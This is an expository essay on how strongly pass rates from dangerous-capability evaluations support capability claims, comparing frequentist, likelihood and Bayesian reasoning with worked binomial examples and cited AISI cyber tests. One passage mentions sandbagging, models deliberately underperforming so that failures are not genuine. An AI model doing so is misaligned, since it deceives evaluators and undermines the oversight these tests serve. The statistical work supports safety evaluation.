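# How Strongly Does a Dangerous-Capability Test Support a Claim of Capability? Frequentist, Likelihood and Bayesian Answers

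## From a pass rate to a claim of capability

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help to cause serious harm, such as breaking into a company's computer network or guiding a novice through work on a biological weapon. Evaluators give the model a task, let it try several times and count the successes. Developers and governments then use the count when they decide whether to release a model and what safeguards it needs. To use it this way, they have to infer what the model is capable of from the handful of attempts the evaluators observed. The resulting claim covers every attempt the model might make under the same conditions, and often under others. Statisticians have three rival accounts of how strongly such data support such a claim, known as frequentist, likelihood and Bayesian, and the accounts disagree for some results.

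The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes several forms of evaluation, based on practice among the industry body's members. A developer may compare a new model's scores with those of an older model that it judged safe enough to release. It may test one skill that experts regard as a bottleneck for attackers, such as laboratory technique, or simulate a long stretch of an attack from end to end. To choose, the developer starts from a threat model, an account of how severe harm could come about, usually drawn up with experts in the field.

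In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, published a typical result in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The evaluation included "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, completed the whole attack in 3 of its 10 attempts. Each attempt is an independent run that the evaluators score as a success or a failure. The pass rate is the share of attempts that succeeded, k out of n, here 3 out of 10. This scoring ignores partial progress. Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, but a run that stalled at the last step would count the same as one that never got started.

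Even the number of runs, n, can require a judgment. AISI later built a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that those two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in 12 runs out of 12, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs before an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Dropping that run gives 11 out of 11, and counting it as a failure gives 11 out of 12. Dropping it is reasonable if the fault had nothing to do with the model, but not if runs that were going badly were also more likely to crash.

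The pass rate describes the attempts that took place. Evaluators use it to estimate the success rate, p, which is the unknown long-run probability that an attempt succeeds under the stated test conditions. This probability depends on those conditions as well as on the model. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, stresses that a measured rate depends jointly on the model, the elicitation, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling, and that a change in any of the last four can change the rate even if the model stays the same. Elicitation means the prompts, tools and training that evaluators use to bring out a model's best performance. In the April test, AISI capped each run at 100 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), and performance was still improving at the cap. With a higher cap, the same model would probably have had a higher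 p.

### What "capable" can mean

Someone who reads "3 out of 10" and concludes that Mythos Preview "is capable of taking over a corporate network" could mean any of three things, and the evidence for each is different.

The weakest reading of a capability claim, the existence claim, is that there are conditions under which some attempt at the task succeeds. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, makes this kind of claim when it reports that GPT-6 Astra "solved 20 of 22 challenges at least once" on one set of tasks. For another set, it reports an average success rate, which rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. That figure bears on a rate claim, which holds that the model succeeds at or above some rate. Neither kind of figure can be calculated from the other, because a model could solve 20 of 22 challenges at least once while failing most of its attempts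 at every one of them.

Machine-learning researchers who define capability formally tend to define it as a rate. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present if average performance over many questions and prompts stays significantly above a baseline and survives small changes of wording. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets two cut-offs: a bound close to zero, below which success counts as practically impossible, and a higher bound for reliable solvability, meant to exclude "lucky guesses". *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) similarly treats a single failed item as an observation, not yet a diagnosis, because the failure may come from ambiguous wording or an error in reading the answer.

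These definitions suit people who want to improve a model. For someone worried about misuse, a lucky guess can be enough, since an attacker who fails may be free to try again. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in m tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ. With ten tries, a success rate of 1% gives the attacker about a 10% chance, and a success rate of 10% gives about 65%. Anthropic has similarly argued for scoring models on several attempts per task because this "better captures the behavior of a motivated attacker or defender". So the success rate that should cause worry depends on how many tries an attacker gets, which depends on facts outside the test. In AISI's simulation a clumsy step had no penalty, but on a monitored network it might end the attack.

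Those outside facts belong to the strongest reading, the consequence claim that the capability would matter in the world. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, Carter Musheno's 2026 essay for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, says that supporting this claim requires an evaluator to measure how much closer the model brings a particular actor to a specified harm, not just whether it completes an impressive task. A model that explains uranium enrichment doesn't supply centrifuges, so the same answer would help a novice little but might help a state with a nuclear programme a good deal. AISI was careful on this point. It concluded that Mythos Preview was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access, but said that it could not be sure about well-defended ones because its simulation had no active defenders.

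Company policies usually define dangerous capabilities by working back from their consequences. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* derives its "critical capability levels" by tracing the main paths from a model to severe harm and identifying the minimum capabilities a model would need to follow them. One way a model can meet OpenAI's Critical threshold in cybersecurity is by being able to devise and execute novel end-to-end attacks on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. That definition doesn't include a success rate. It covers a model that succeeds once in a thousand tries if it is an existence claim, but if it is a rate claim, someone still has to supply the rate. Statistics can be used to calculate how many successes to expect at a given rate, but not to choose the rate or to determine whether results against a simulated company would hold against a real one.

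### The binomial model and the likelihood

To get from k and n to p, all three schools can start from the same model of how the data arise. Suppose that every attempt has the same probability p of success and that no attempt influences another. Any particular sequence with k successes and n − k failures then has probability pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ: one factor of p for each success and one factor of 1 − p for each failure. Several sequences give the same count, because the successes can fall in different places. Write C(n, k) for the number of such sequences. The probability of exactly k successes is

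P(k successes in n attempts) = C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

This is the binomial distribution. Its assumptions are plausible when the same model attempts one task repeatedly, starting fresh each time, and the runs differ because of randomness in its output. They fail when evaluators pool easy and hard tasks and treat every run as having the same p, or when a fault in the test environment spoils several runs at once.

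With p fixed and k varying, the formula gives the probability of each result an evaluation might produce, and these probabilities add up to 1. After the evaluation, k is known and p is not, so one can hold k fixed and vary p instead. The formula then gives the probability of the observed result under each candidate success rate. This function of p is called the likelihood function.

For AISI's 3 successes in 10 attempts, the likelihood of a success rate p is 120 × p³ × (1 − p)⁷, where 120 is the number of possible orders of three successes and seven failures. The likelihood peaks at 0.267 when p = 30%, and is 0.057 at 10% and 0.042 at 60%. The result is therefore between four and five times as probable if the success rate is 30% as it is if the rate is 10%. This quotient is called a likelihood ratio. From here on, the worrying hypothesis is always in the numerator and the reassuring one in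 the denominator, so values above 1 favour the worrying hypothesis.

The figure 0.267 is the probability of the data if the success rate is 30%, not the probability that the success rate is 30%. The likelihoods of all the possible values of p don't form a probability distribution, because the area under this curve is 1/11 rather than 1. Turning likelihoods into probabilities of hypotheses requires a prior distribution over p, and much of the disagreement between the schools is about whether to use one.

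### Why success and failure are not mirror images

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that a success conclusively establishes that a capability is present, while failures cannot put an upper limit on what a model can do. The binomial model shows why, at least for the claim that p is above zero. A success is impossible if p = 0, so a single genuine success refutes p = 0, but no number of failures can prove it. A null result, an evaluation in which no attempt succeeded, has probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which for any n is close to 1 if p is small enough. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts on average will fail 1,000 times in a row about 90% of the time.

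Since p depends on the test conditions as well as the model, more attempts under the same conditions cannot settle what the model could do under others. Even a p of exactly zero under one set of prompts and tools would leave that open, and evaluators have no principled way to tell whether their elicitation was the best possible. In April, Mythos Preview failed to complete "Cooling Tower", AISI's simulation of an attack on industrial control systems. AISI declined to infer that the model was bad at such attacks, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network. By May, AISI reported, a newer version had solved the same simulation in 3 of 10 attempts. These successes do not prove that April's version could have done it, but they show that its failures were weak evidence about what the next version could do.

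The asymmetry holds only if the results are genuine. A success does not demonstrate the capability if the model found the answer in the test environment, and failures are not genuine if the model was sandbagging, that is, deliberately underperforming. More important for the statistics, the asymmetry applies to the existence claim and not to rate claims. Kaur compares a 1% rate of harmful answers with a 0.5% rate in a test of 520 prompts, and finds that getting no harmful answers is stronger evidence than getting one would be. When a hypothesis predicts several successes, their absence counts against it, but working out how much requires specific hypotheses and a specific number of attempts.

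### A small example for all three schools

Suppose that evaluators give a model 30 attempts at one hazardous task. That number is realistic, since *Cybench*, a reference page on a public set of hacking challenges, lists 30 trials per challenge for three of Anthropic's Claude models and 10 for Mythos Preview. The evaluators would regard a success rate of 1% as reassuring and a rate of 10% as worrying. Over 30 attempts, a model would succeed 0.3 times on average at the 1% rate and 3 times at the 10% rate. This section compares three possible outcomes.

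| Successes in 30 attempts | Pass rate | Likelihood of a success rate p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | (1 − p)³⁰ |
| 1 | 3.3% | 30 × p × (1 − p)²⁹ |
| 3 | 10% | 4,060 × p³ × (1 − p)²⁷ |

Both rates are above zero, so a single success refutes neither. The example concerns only a rate claim. Each rival is a point hypothesis, which fixes the success rate at one value. Real concerns are seldom limited to one rate. An evaluator who worries about 10% presumably also worries about 20%, and "10% or more" is a composite hypothesis, which allows a range of success rates. The binomial formula gives a point hypothesis a single likelihood, but it gives a composite hypothesis a different likelihood for every rate in the range. Much of the later argument depends on how to handle those multiple likelihoods.

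### Royall's three questions

People who disagree about what such a result means may be answering different questions. The statistician Richard Royall distinguished three: what to believe, how to act, and how to interpret the observations as evidence. Mayo (2014) sets these out in *BREAKING THE (Royall) LAW! (of likelihood) (C)* before criticizing his answers.

Royall gives the example of a patient with a positive result on a medical test. Suppose, using invented figures, that the test is positive for 90% of people who have a disease and 5% of people who do not, and that one person in 1,000 has the disease. Of 100,000 people, 90 of the 100 who have the disease test positive, as do 4,995 of the 99,900 who do not. A randomly chosen person with a positive result therefore has the disease with a probability of 90 in 5,085, or about 1.8%. The doctor should believe that the patient is probably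 healthy. The result is still evidence of the disease, because it is 18 times as probable in a sick person as in a healthy one, and Royall insists that it would be simply wrong to call it evidence of health because the patient is probably healthy. What the doctor should do also depends on the benefits and harms of treatment. A 1.8% chance of a fatal disease may justify a harmless treatment but does not justify dangerous surgery.

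Here, one in 1,000 is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the test, and 1.8% is the posterior, its probability after the test. A clinic can often get the prior for a disease by counting cases. Nobody has comparable records of AI models with known success rates at breaking into networks, which is one reason an evaluator might want to report the evidence and leave the prior to others.

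The questions are as easy to confuse in decisions about AI models as in decisions about patients. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote of its then unreleased Astra model that "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time". This makes most sense as a reason for precaution, and so as part of an answer about what to do. It does not mean that Astra probably had the capability, and it does not measure how strongly the tests favoured that view.

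Royall associated each question with a school of statistics. Bayesians focus on belief and ask how probable the capability is after the test. Likelihoodists, including Royall, focus on evidence and ask which of two hypotheses the data favour, and by how much. Frequentists, in his classification, focus on action and ask how often a rule for acting on test results would lead to error if used repeatedly.

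Many frequentists reject the role he gave them. His description fits the tradition of Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who treated tests as rules of conduct. It fits Ronald Fisher less well, because Fisher wanted an objective, quantitative aid to drawing conclusions from observations (Goodman, 1993). Mayo goes further and argues that the question of evidence belongs to the frequentists. She objects that comparing likelihoods alone cannot show whether the data are good evidence for either hypothesis. To judge that, one must know how severely the test probed the claim, which depends on results the test could have produced but did not.

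## The frequentist view: evidence is as good as the test that produced it

Mayo's objection rests on the idea, shared by all frequentists, that the weight of a result depends on the procedure that produced it. Thirty failed attempts are good evidence of a low success rate only if a model with a high rate would almost certainly have succeeded at least once. A frequentist therefore treats p as a fixed but unknown number and assigns no probability to its possible values. Probabilities describe only how often the evaluation would produce each result if p had a given value.

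The argument for this approach starts from how easy it is to find a hypothesis that fits the data. Suppose a model succeeds on attempts 4, 11 and 27 out of 30. Someone could propose that it was bound to succeed on exactly those attempts and fail on all the others. That hypothesis gives the observed sequence a probability of 1, while a constant success rate of 10% gives it a probability of about 1 in 17,000. But someone could have constructed such a hypothesis for any sequence of results, so its perfect fit is no reason to believe it. In *Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence* (2018), Mayo argues that a good fit counts for little unless the hypothesis would probably have fitted badly if it were false. Allan Birnbaum, a statistician who had at first favoured the likelihood approach, came to think that likelihoods offered no control over "probabilities of erroneous interpretations".

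There is also a practical argument, probably the stronger one for AI evaluations. Suppose a regulator clears every model that has no successes in 30 attempts. On average, this rule will clear at most 4.2% of models whose success rate is 10% or more, however common such models are and whatever anyone believed about them beforehand. This limit is useful because nobody knows how common they are, and the regulator can calculate it before testing any models.

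### Fisher's p-value

Fisher's measure, the p-value, needs one hypothesis and a ranking of the possible results by how badly they fit it. The p-value is the probability, if the hypothesis is true, of a result that fits at least as badly as the observed one. For example, the hypothesis might be that p is 10% and the observation a null result in 30 attempts. Low counts fit this hypothesis badly and no count is lower than zero, so the p-value is the probability of a null result, 0.9³⁰ = 0.042. Either the hypothesis is false or we have seen a result that would occur only about one time in 24 if it were true.

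The evaluators' real worry is the composite hypothesis "10% or more", but the p-value is still 0.042. Frequentists report the largest p-value that any rate in the range would give, and 10% gives the largest because any higher rate makes 30 failures less probable.

Three successes count against the reassuring hypothesis, that p is 1% or less, and the results that fit it badly are now the high counts. A model with a p of 1% would have no successes with probability 0.740, one with probability 0.224 and two with probability 0.033, which leaves 0.003 for three or more.

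| Successes in 30 attempts | p-value against "10% or more" | p-value against "1% or less" | Exact 95% interval for p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.042 | 1 | 0% to 11.6% |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.1% to 17.2% |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.003 | 2.1% to 26.5% |

One success in 30 attempts casts little doubt on either hypothesis. All these figures are for a test in which the evaluators decided in advance to make 30 attempts, and a different stopping rule could change them.

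### Neyman and Pearson's error rates

Neyman and Pearson wanted a rule for acting, chosen before the data come in. The evaluators pick a hypothesis to test, set a limit on how often they would reject it if it were true (called α, usually 5%), and list the results that will lead them to reject it. For example, they might reject the hypothesis that a model's success rate is 10% or more, and so clear the model, only if it fails all 30 attempts. A model with a 10% success rate would be cleared 4.2% of the time, which is within the limit.

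The 4.2% is the error rate of the rule, not of any one result, which is the main difference from Fisher's p-value. Chugg, Lardy and colleagues note in *On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing* that classical testing is valid only if the analyst fixes α before any analysis, so the analyst cannot change it later in response to new concerns about the consequences of a false positive. A developer who sees a p-value of 0.042 and then announces a 5% standard has not run a test with a 5% error rate, because the same developer might have announced a 20% standard after one success and a p-value of 0.18.

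A rule can also go wrong by failing to clear a model that deserves it. The power of a test is the probability that it rejects the tested hypothesis when some specified alternative is true. For a model at 1%, the power here is 0.99³⁰, or 74%. About a quarter of the time, then, a model with the reassuring rate will have at least one success and stay uncleared. Evaluators can do better by running more attempts and tolerating a success or two:

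| Attempts | Successes allowed | Chance of clearing a model at 10% | Chance of clearing a model at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 35% | 90% |
| 30 | 0 | 4.2% | 74% |
| 46 | 1 | 4.8% | 92% |
| 61 | 2 | 4.9% | 98% |

The choice of which hypothesis to test matters a great deal. Under the rule above, a model counts as dangerous until the data rule that out. Many researchers instead test the hypothesis that there is no danger and look for a significant result against it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) discusses this approach for studies of harmful uplift, which measure how much an AI model improves people's performance at dangerous tasks. Because missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm in these studies, the paper recommends a power of at least 95% at an α of 5%. Behavioural scientists usually aim for lower power.

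Thirty attempts fall well short of that standard. To reject "1% or less" at the 5% level, evaluators need at least two successes, and a model that succeeds 10% of the time has an 18% chance of getting fewer than two. Keeping both error rates below 5% for these two success rates takes at least 61 attempts.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* also warns against offering "no significant difference" as evidence of safety. Five failures in five attempts are not significantly different from what a 1% success rate predicts, but a model with a 10% success rate would also fail all five attempts 59% of the time. The paper recommends an equivalence test instead, in which researchers must show that the effect lies within limits they set beforehand.

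### Severity

Long-run error rates suit a regulator who screens many models, but they are less obviously relevant to someone drawing a conclusion from one result on one model. Mayo and Spanos (2006), in *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, argue that error probabilities matter here too, because they show which claims have passed a severe test. A claim passes a severe test if the data agree with it and if the test would very probably have produced a result that agreed with it less well, had the claim been false. *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* stresses that severity depends on the result the test actually gave, whereas power depends on a cut-off the tester fixes in advance.

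After a null result in 30 attempts, the claim that p is below 10% has passed a fairly severe test. If p were at least 10%, the chance of one or more successes would be at least 1 − 0.9³⁰ = 0.96. The claim that p is below 5% has a severity of only 1 − 0.95³⁰ = 0.79, because a model with a 5% success rate would fail 30 times in a row about one time in five. For "below 1%" the severity is 0.26, so the null result is poor evidence for that claim. If p were 1%, the test would probably not have exposed the error.

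The same calculation also shows when a claim of high capability is poorly supported. After 3 successes in 30, the claim that p is above 1% has a severity of 0.997. But the severity is 0.81 for "above 5%" and only 0.41 for "above 10%", even though the observed pass rate was exactly 10%. The result is strong evidence that p is above the reassuring rate of 1%, but not that it reaches the worrying rate of 10%.

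The arithmetic isn't new, since each severity is one minus the p-value against the opposite claim. Mayo and Spanos add the requirement to calculate it for every claim that someone might want to draw from the result. They don't say how high the severity must be for evaluators to accept a claim, and any fixed threshold will let some false claims through. If p is exactly 10%, the false claim "below 10%" will reach a severity of 0.95 in up to 5% of evaluations, no matter how many attempts each evaluation includes. *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* shows that severity converges as the sample grows only if the threshold depends on the sample size.

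### Exact intervals and the rule of three

Evaluators can find an upper bound on the success rate by testing every possible rate and keeping those that the test does not reject. If all n attempts fail, a test at the 5% level does not reject a rate p when (1 − p)ⁿ is at least 0.05. The highest such rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), a formula that *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) describes as the dual of the test. For n = 30, this gives a 95% upper bound of 9.5%. The claim that the success rate is below this bound has a severity of exactly 0.95. *Severity Testing*, a primer on Mayo's method, proposes using confidence intervals as a shortcut for judging severity.

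The upper bound is about 3/n, which is simple enough to work out in one's head. For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the condition (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 becomes np ≈ 3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons reading reports of operations without complications, provided that there were more than 30 patients. The rule gives 10% for 30 attempts, where the exact bound is 9.5%, and 30% for 10 attempts, where the exact bound is 26%.

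The same rule shows how many attempts it takes to rule out a low success rate. With no successes, 299 attempts bring the upper bound down to 1%, and 2,995 bring it down to 0.1%. A null result on Kaur's test of 520 prompts gives an upper bound of 0.57%. This is only weak evidence against a harmful-answer rate of 0.1%, because a model with that rate would give no harmful answers 59% of the time. Kaur concludes more generally that null results become less informative as the harm becomes rarer.

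When there are both successes and failures, evaluators usually want a lower bound as well as an upper one. The exact interval that Clopper and Pearson introduced in 1934 contains every rate that is not rejected by either of two tests, one for being too low and one for being too high, each with an error of at most 2.5%. For 3 successes in 30, it runs from 2.1% to 26.5%. For 0 successes in 30, it reaches 11.6%, whereas the one-sided bound was 9.5%, because each of its tests allows only 2.5% error instead of 5%. The same 30 failures therefore exclude a rate of 10% under the one-sided convention but not under the two-sided one, so a report that says only "95%" is incomplete.

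The exact intervals for AISI's published results are wide. Claude Mythos Preview's 3 successes in 10 attempts at "The Last Ones" are compatible with any success rate from 6.7% to 65%. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 out of 12 on Zero Energy gives a lower limit of 74%. For GPT-6 Astra, dropping the run that the infrastructure fault interrupted gives a lower limit of 72%, and counting it as a failure gives 62%.

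### When evaluators can conclude that a capability is absent

In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (ICML 2026), Bukkapatnam and Karuturi apply this reasoning to safety claims. They observe that evaluators readily produce evidence that a model can do something but rarely produce rigorous evidence that it cannot. They propose a one-sided test for absence. Evaluators set a threshold success rate p₀, run n independent trials, and conclude that the capability is absent only if the number of successes, k, is low enough to reject every success rate at or above p₀.

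"Absent" here means only "below p₀", and the choice of p₀ determines how many attempts the evaluators need. With p₀ at 10%, 28 attempts are too few to support a conclusion of absence at the 5% level, because even 28 failures give a p-value of 0.052. Ten failures in 10 attempts give a p-value of 0.35, so a developer who runs only 10 attempts could not conclude absence even if the model's true success rate were zero.

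Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive exact tests and power curves for this problem, along with a sequential version that needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. From published data, they find that several widely cited evaluations with negative findings are underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. Those models may still have lacked the capabilities, but the evaluations were too small to support the conclusions people drew from them. Evaluators can avoid this mistake by doing the power calculation before they run the first attempt.

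### From one attempt to a campaign

These bounds concern a single attempt, but an attacker may make many. If attempts are independent, n attempts with no success give a 95% upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(m/n) on the chance of at least one success in m further tries. After 30 failures, the bound for an attacker with ten tries is 63%. To lower it to 1%, the evaluators would need 2,981 attempts with no success.

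Evaluators can learn more from their attempts if the task has several steps and they are willing to make stronger assumptions. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, analyse evaluations that divide a task into ordered milestones and start the model from a prepared state at the beginning of each one. A "clean sheet" means that every one of these runs fails. They find that what evaluators can certify from a clean sheet about a campaign of B attempts, where an attempt is one try at one milestone, depends on what happens after a failure. A model that is sent back to the start after each failure needs an unbroken run of successes through all the milestones, whereas a model that keeps its progress loses only one attempt.

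Their main example uses a record that Phuong and colleagues published in 2024. Two of Google's models, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra, had each failed all ten unguided runs at each of four milestones. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues ask how long a campaign can be before the chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence:

1. They look for the most dangerous model that the record does not exclude. Forty failures have a probability of 2.5% if the success rate at every milestone is 8.8%, and among the combinations of rates that remain possible, this one makes four successes in a row most probable.
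2. At that rate, the chance of four successes in a row is about 1 in 16,600.
3. If every failure sends the model back to the start, such a run could end at any of B − 3 points in the campaign. The chance of completing the task is therefore at most (B − 3)/16,600, which stays below 1% as long as B is no more than 169.

A computer-assisted calculation raises the limit from 169 to 185. But if the model keeps its progress, it needs only four successes in total, and evaluators can use the same record to certify no more than 10 attempts. The gap is much larger for longer campaigns. To certify a risk of at most 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts at a four-milestone task, evaluators would need about 1,200 failures if progress is lost and about 16 million if it is kept.

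The certificate also depends on what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption. It holds that the model's chance of passing a milestone is never higher than it was from the prepared state, whatever happened earlier in the campaign. The evaluation does not test this assumption, which would be false if the model learned from its failures or if a hidden common cause made several attempts succeed together. There is some evidence against it, since Højmark and colleagues reported in 2024 that estimates built from milestones can understate how often models complete the whole task. The model must also have no route to the goal that skips a milestone. These are demanding conditions for a real attack on a computer network, where an intruder who loses one foothold often keeps the passwords it found there, so the figure of 10 attempts may be closer to the truth than 169.

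### Which intervals keep their promise

A method for computing 95% confidence intervals is supposed to produce intervals that contain the true success rate, p, in at least 95% of repeated evaluations. The actual percentage is called the method's coverage. Because coverage is a property of the method, anyone can check it by simulating evaluations with a known p, and two recent studies have done so for small AI evaluations.

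The interval in most textbooks is the pass rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of large samples are approximately normally distributed. After a null result the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval shrinks to the single point zero, which implies that p is certainly zero. In the 30-attempt example, a model with a true pass rate of 1% produces a null result 74% of the time. The interval misses the true rate in all of those cases, so its coverage is about 26% instead of the intended 95%.

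Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured the problem across many success rates. They drew 100 true rates at random between 0 and 1 and simulated 200 datasets for each rate at each sample size of 3, 10, 30 and 100. Even at 100, the textbook interval with a nominal 95% coverage contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval and a Bayesian credible interval both did well at every size. The Wilson interval is a frequentist method that calculates the standard error separately for each candidate rate instead of estimating it from the pass rate. The Bayesian interval started by treating all rates as equally probable. For 3 successes in 30, the two are nearly identical, at 3.5% to 25.6% for Wilson and 3.6% to 25.8% for the Bayesian interval. Bowyer and colleagues judged the exact interval too wide.

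However, this test favored the Bayesian interval. The simulated rates came from the same uniform distribution that the interval assumes, which guarantees that its average coverage is correct. Bowyer and colleagues also tried other distributions and found that Bayesian coverage generally did not fall below that of the textbook method, but that is a weak standard. The frequentist guarantee is stricter than one about average coverage because it applies to every value of p, including the low values that matter most for dangerous capabilities.

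Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, comes closer to testing that promise. To choose the default methods for evalstats, a software package for analysing AI evaluations, Arawjo simulated 2,000 datasets for each combination of sample size, up to 100, and twelve fixed success rates from 2% to 98%. The results include each method's worst coverage for any combination as well as its average:

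| Nominal 95% interval | Average coverage | Worst coverage | Average width (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook (central limit theorem) | 82.6% | 16.6% | 18 |
| Bootstrap (resampling the data) | 82.5% | 16.6% | 18 |
| Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% | 21 |
| Jeffreys (Bayesian) | 95.6% | 89.0% | 20 |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 97.6% | 95.0% | 23 |

By this frequentist standard, the Jeffreys interval, whose prior gives extra weight to rates near 0 and 1, is about as good as Wilson's. Arawjo recommends Wilson's out of a preference for a frequentist method "for consistency", not because it performs better. Only the exact interval achieved its stated coverage in the worst case, but it was about two percentage points wider than Wilson's on average. The extra width seems worth accepting when the purpose is to rule out a dangerous success rate. Evalstats reports no statistics for fewer than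 15 data points, so it would report none for AISI's runs of 10 and 12 attempts.

### Why a p-value is not the probability that a model is dangerous

The probability that a model is dangerous depends partly on how common dangerous models are among those tested. A p-value of 0.042 therefore doesn't mean that the model has a 4.2% probability of being dangerous or a 95.8% probability of being safe, although people often read it that way. Suppose that a regulator tests 1,000 models with 30 attempts each, and that 100 of them are dangerous, with a success rate of 10%, while the other 900 are safe, with a success rate of 1%. The regulator can expect to clear about 4 of the dangerous models and 666 of the safe ones, so fewer than 1% of the cleared models are dangerous. If 900 of the models are dangerous instead, the regulator can expect the same test, with the same p-value and error rates, to clear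 about 38 of them and 74 of the safe ones, so about a third of the cleared models are dangerous.

Critics of frequentist methods conclude that the p-value is the wrong number for deciding on a release, because whoever decides wants to know how probable it is that this model is dangerous. Frequentists reply that the p-value was never meant to be that probability. They don't offer one because, as the example shows, it depends on how common dangerous models are, which the test cannot measure. They can, however, tell the regulator how often the test would let a dangerous model through. Mayo adds that evidence for a claim need not take the form of a probability.

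The reply is sound, but it leaves decision-makers with numbers that are easy to misuse. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a Bayesian paper on events that have not yet occurred, warns that cautious 95% bounds can backfire when people use them in further calculations. Suppose that one model fails all 30 of its attempts and another fails all 300. The upper bounds on their success rates are 9.5% and 1%, and a regulator who used these as estimates would treat the first model as nearly ten times as dangerous, although the only known difference between the two is the number of attempts. The paper advises analysts to be more "candid than conservative" by using everything they know about the rate, including what they knew before the test. A frequentist would answer that an upper bound is the highest rate the test could not rule out, not an estimate, and would ask where prior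 knowledge about a new model's capabilities would come from.

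## The likelihood view: evidence compares two hypotheses

Likelihoodists, like frequentists, are reluctant to assign a prior to a model's capability, but they deny that how strongly a result counts as evidence depends on results that never occurred. In their view, the evidence from 30 attempts depends only on how probable those 30 outcomes are under each hypothesis being compared.

The philosopher Ian Hacking proposed the law of likelihood in 1965, which says that data support one hypothesis over another if they are more probable under the first than under the second. In 1972, the geneticist and statistician Anthony Edwards described how to measure that support. He called the likelihood ratio "the degree to which the data support one hypothesis against the other", provided that both hypotheses belong to the same statistical model (quoted in Lew (2015), *The likelihood principle does not entail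 a ‘sure thing’, ‘evil demon’*). Royall used the same law in 1997 as the basis for a general approach to reporting research.

When attempts are independent, evaluators can calculate the likelihood ratio one attempt at a time. If the worrying success rate is 10% and the reassuring rate is 1%, a success is ten times as probable at the higher rate, so each success multiplies the ratio by 10. A failure is slightly less probable at the higher rate (0.90 against 0.99), so each failure multiplies the ratio by 0.909. Thirty failures and no successes give a ratio of 0.909³⁰ = 0.057, or about 17 to 1 in favour of the reassuring rate. Replacing a failure with a success multiplies the ratio by 11.

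| Successes in 30 attempts | Likelihood ratio, 10% against 1% | Chance of this result at 1% | Chance of this result at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.057 (17 to 1 for the 1% rate) | 74% | 4.2% |
| 1 | 0.63 (1.6 to 1 for the 1% rate) | 22% | 14% |
| 2 | 6.9 | 3.3% | 23% |
| 3 | 76 | 0.3% | 24% |
| 4 or more | 839 or more | 0.02% | 35% |

One success in 30 slightly favours the reassuring rate of 1% over 10%, because a model at 10% would usually succeed more than once. The same result favours either rate over zero, since a single success refutes the claim that the model cannot do the task at all.

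Under the law, a result can support "the capability" only relative to a named alternative. Three successes in 30 favour a success rate of 10% over 1% by 76 to 1, but they favour 1% over 40% by about 12 to 1. Royall's example is a treatment that worked for 9 patients out of 17, when the old treatment's success rate was about 20%. *Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence* sets out his comparison with a standard test, which rejects "20% or less" with a p-value of 0.003. Researchers would conventionally call that very strong evidence that the new treatment is better. Royall notes that the data favour 80% over 20% by only 4 to 1, and favour 20% over 90% by 22 to 1. Mayo replies that the standard test supports only the claim that the rate is somewhat above 20%, and that a frequentist would also call these data terrible evidence for a rate as high as 80%.

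The two sides agree about the numbers in this case but disagree about whether data can be evidence for "above 20%". Likelihoodists usually restrict the law of likelihood to point hypotheses, which Mayo counts against the law in *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014).

Evaluators who don't want to single out two rates can report the whole likelihood curve, or summarise it with the range of rates whose likelihood is at least one-eighth of the maximum. After 30 failures, this range is 0% to 6.7%. After 3 successes in 30, it is 2.4% to 24.6%, close to the exact 95% confidence interval of 2.1% to 26.5%. Unlike the confidence interval, though, the likelihood interval has no guarantee about how often such intervals contain the true rate.

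### Why leave out priors and unobserved results

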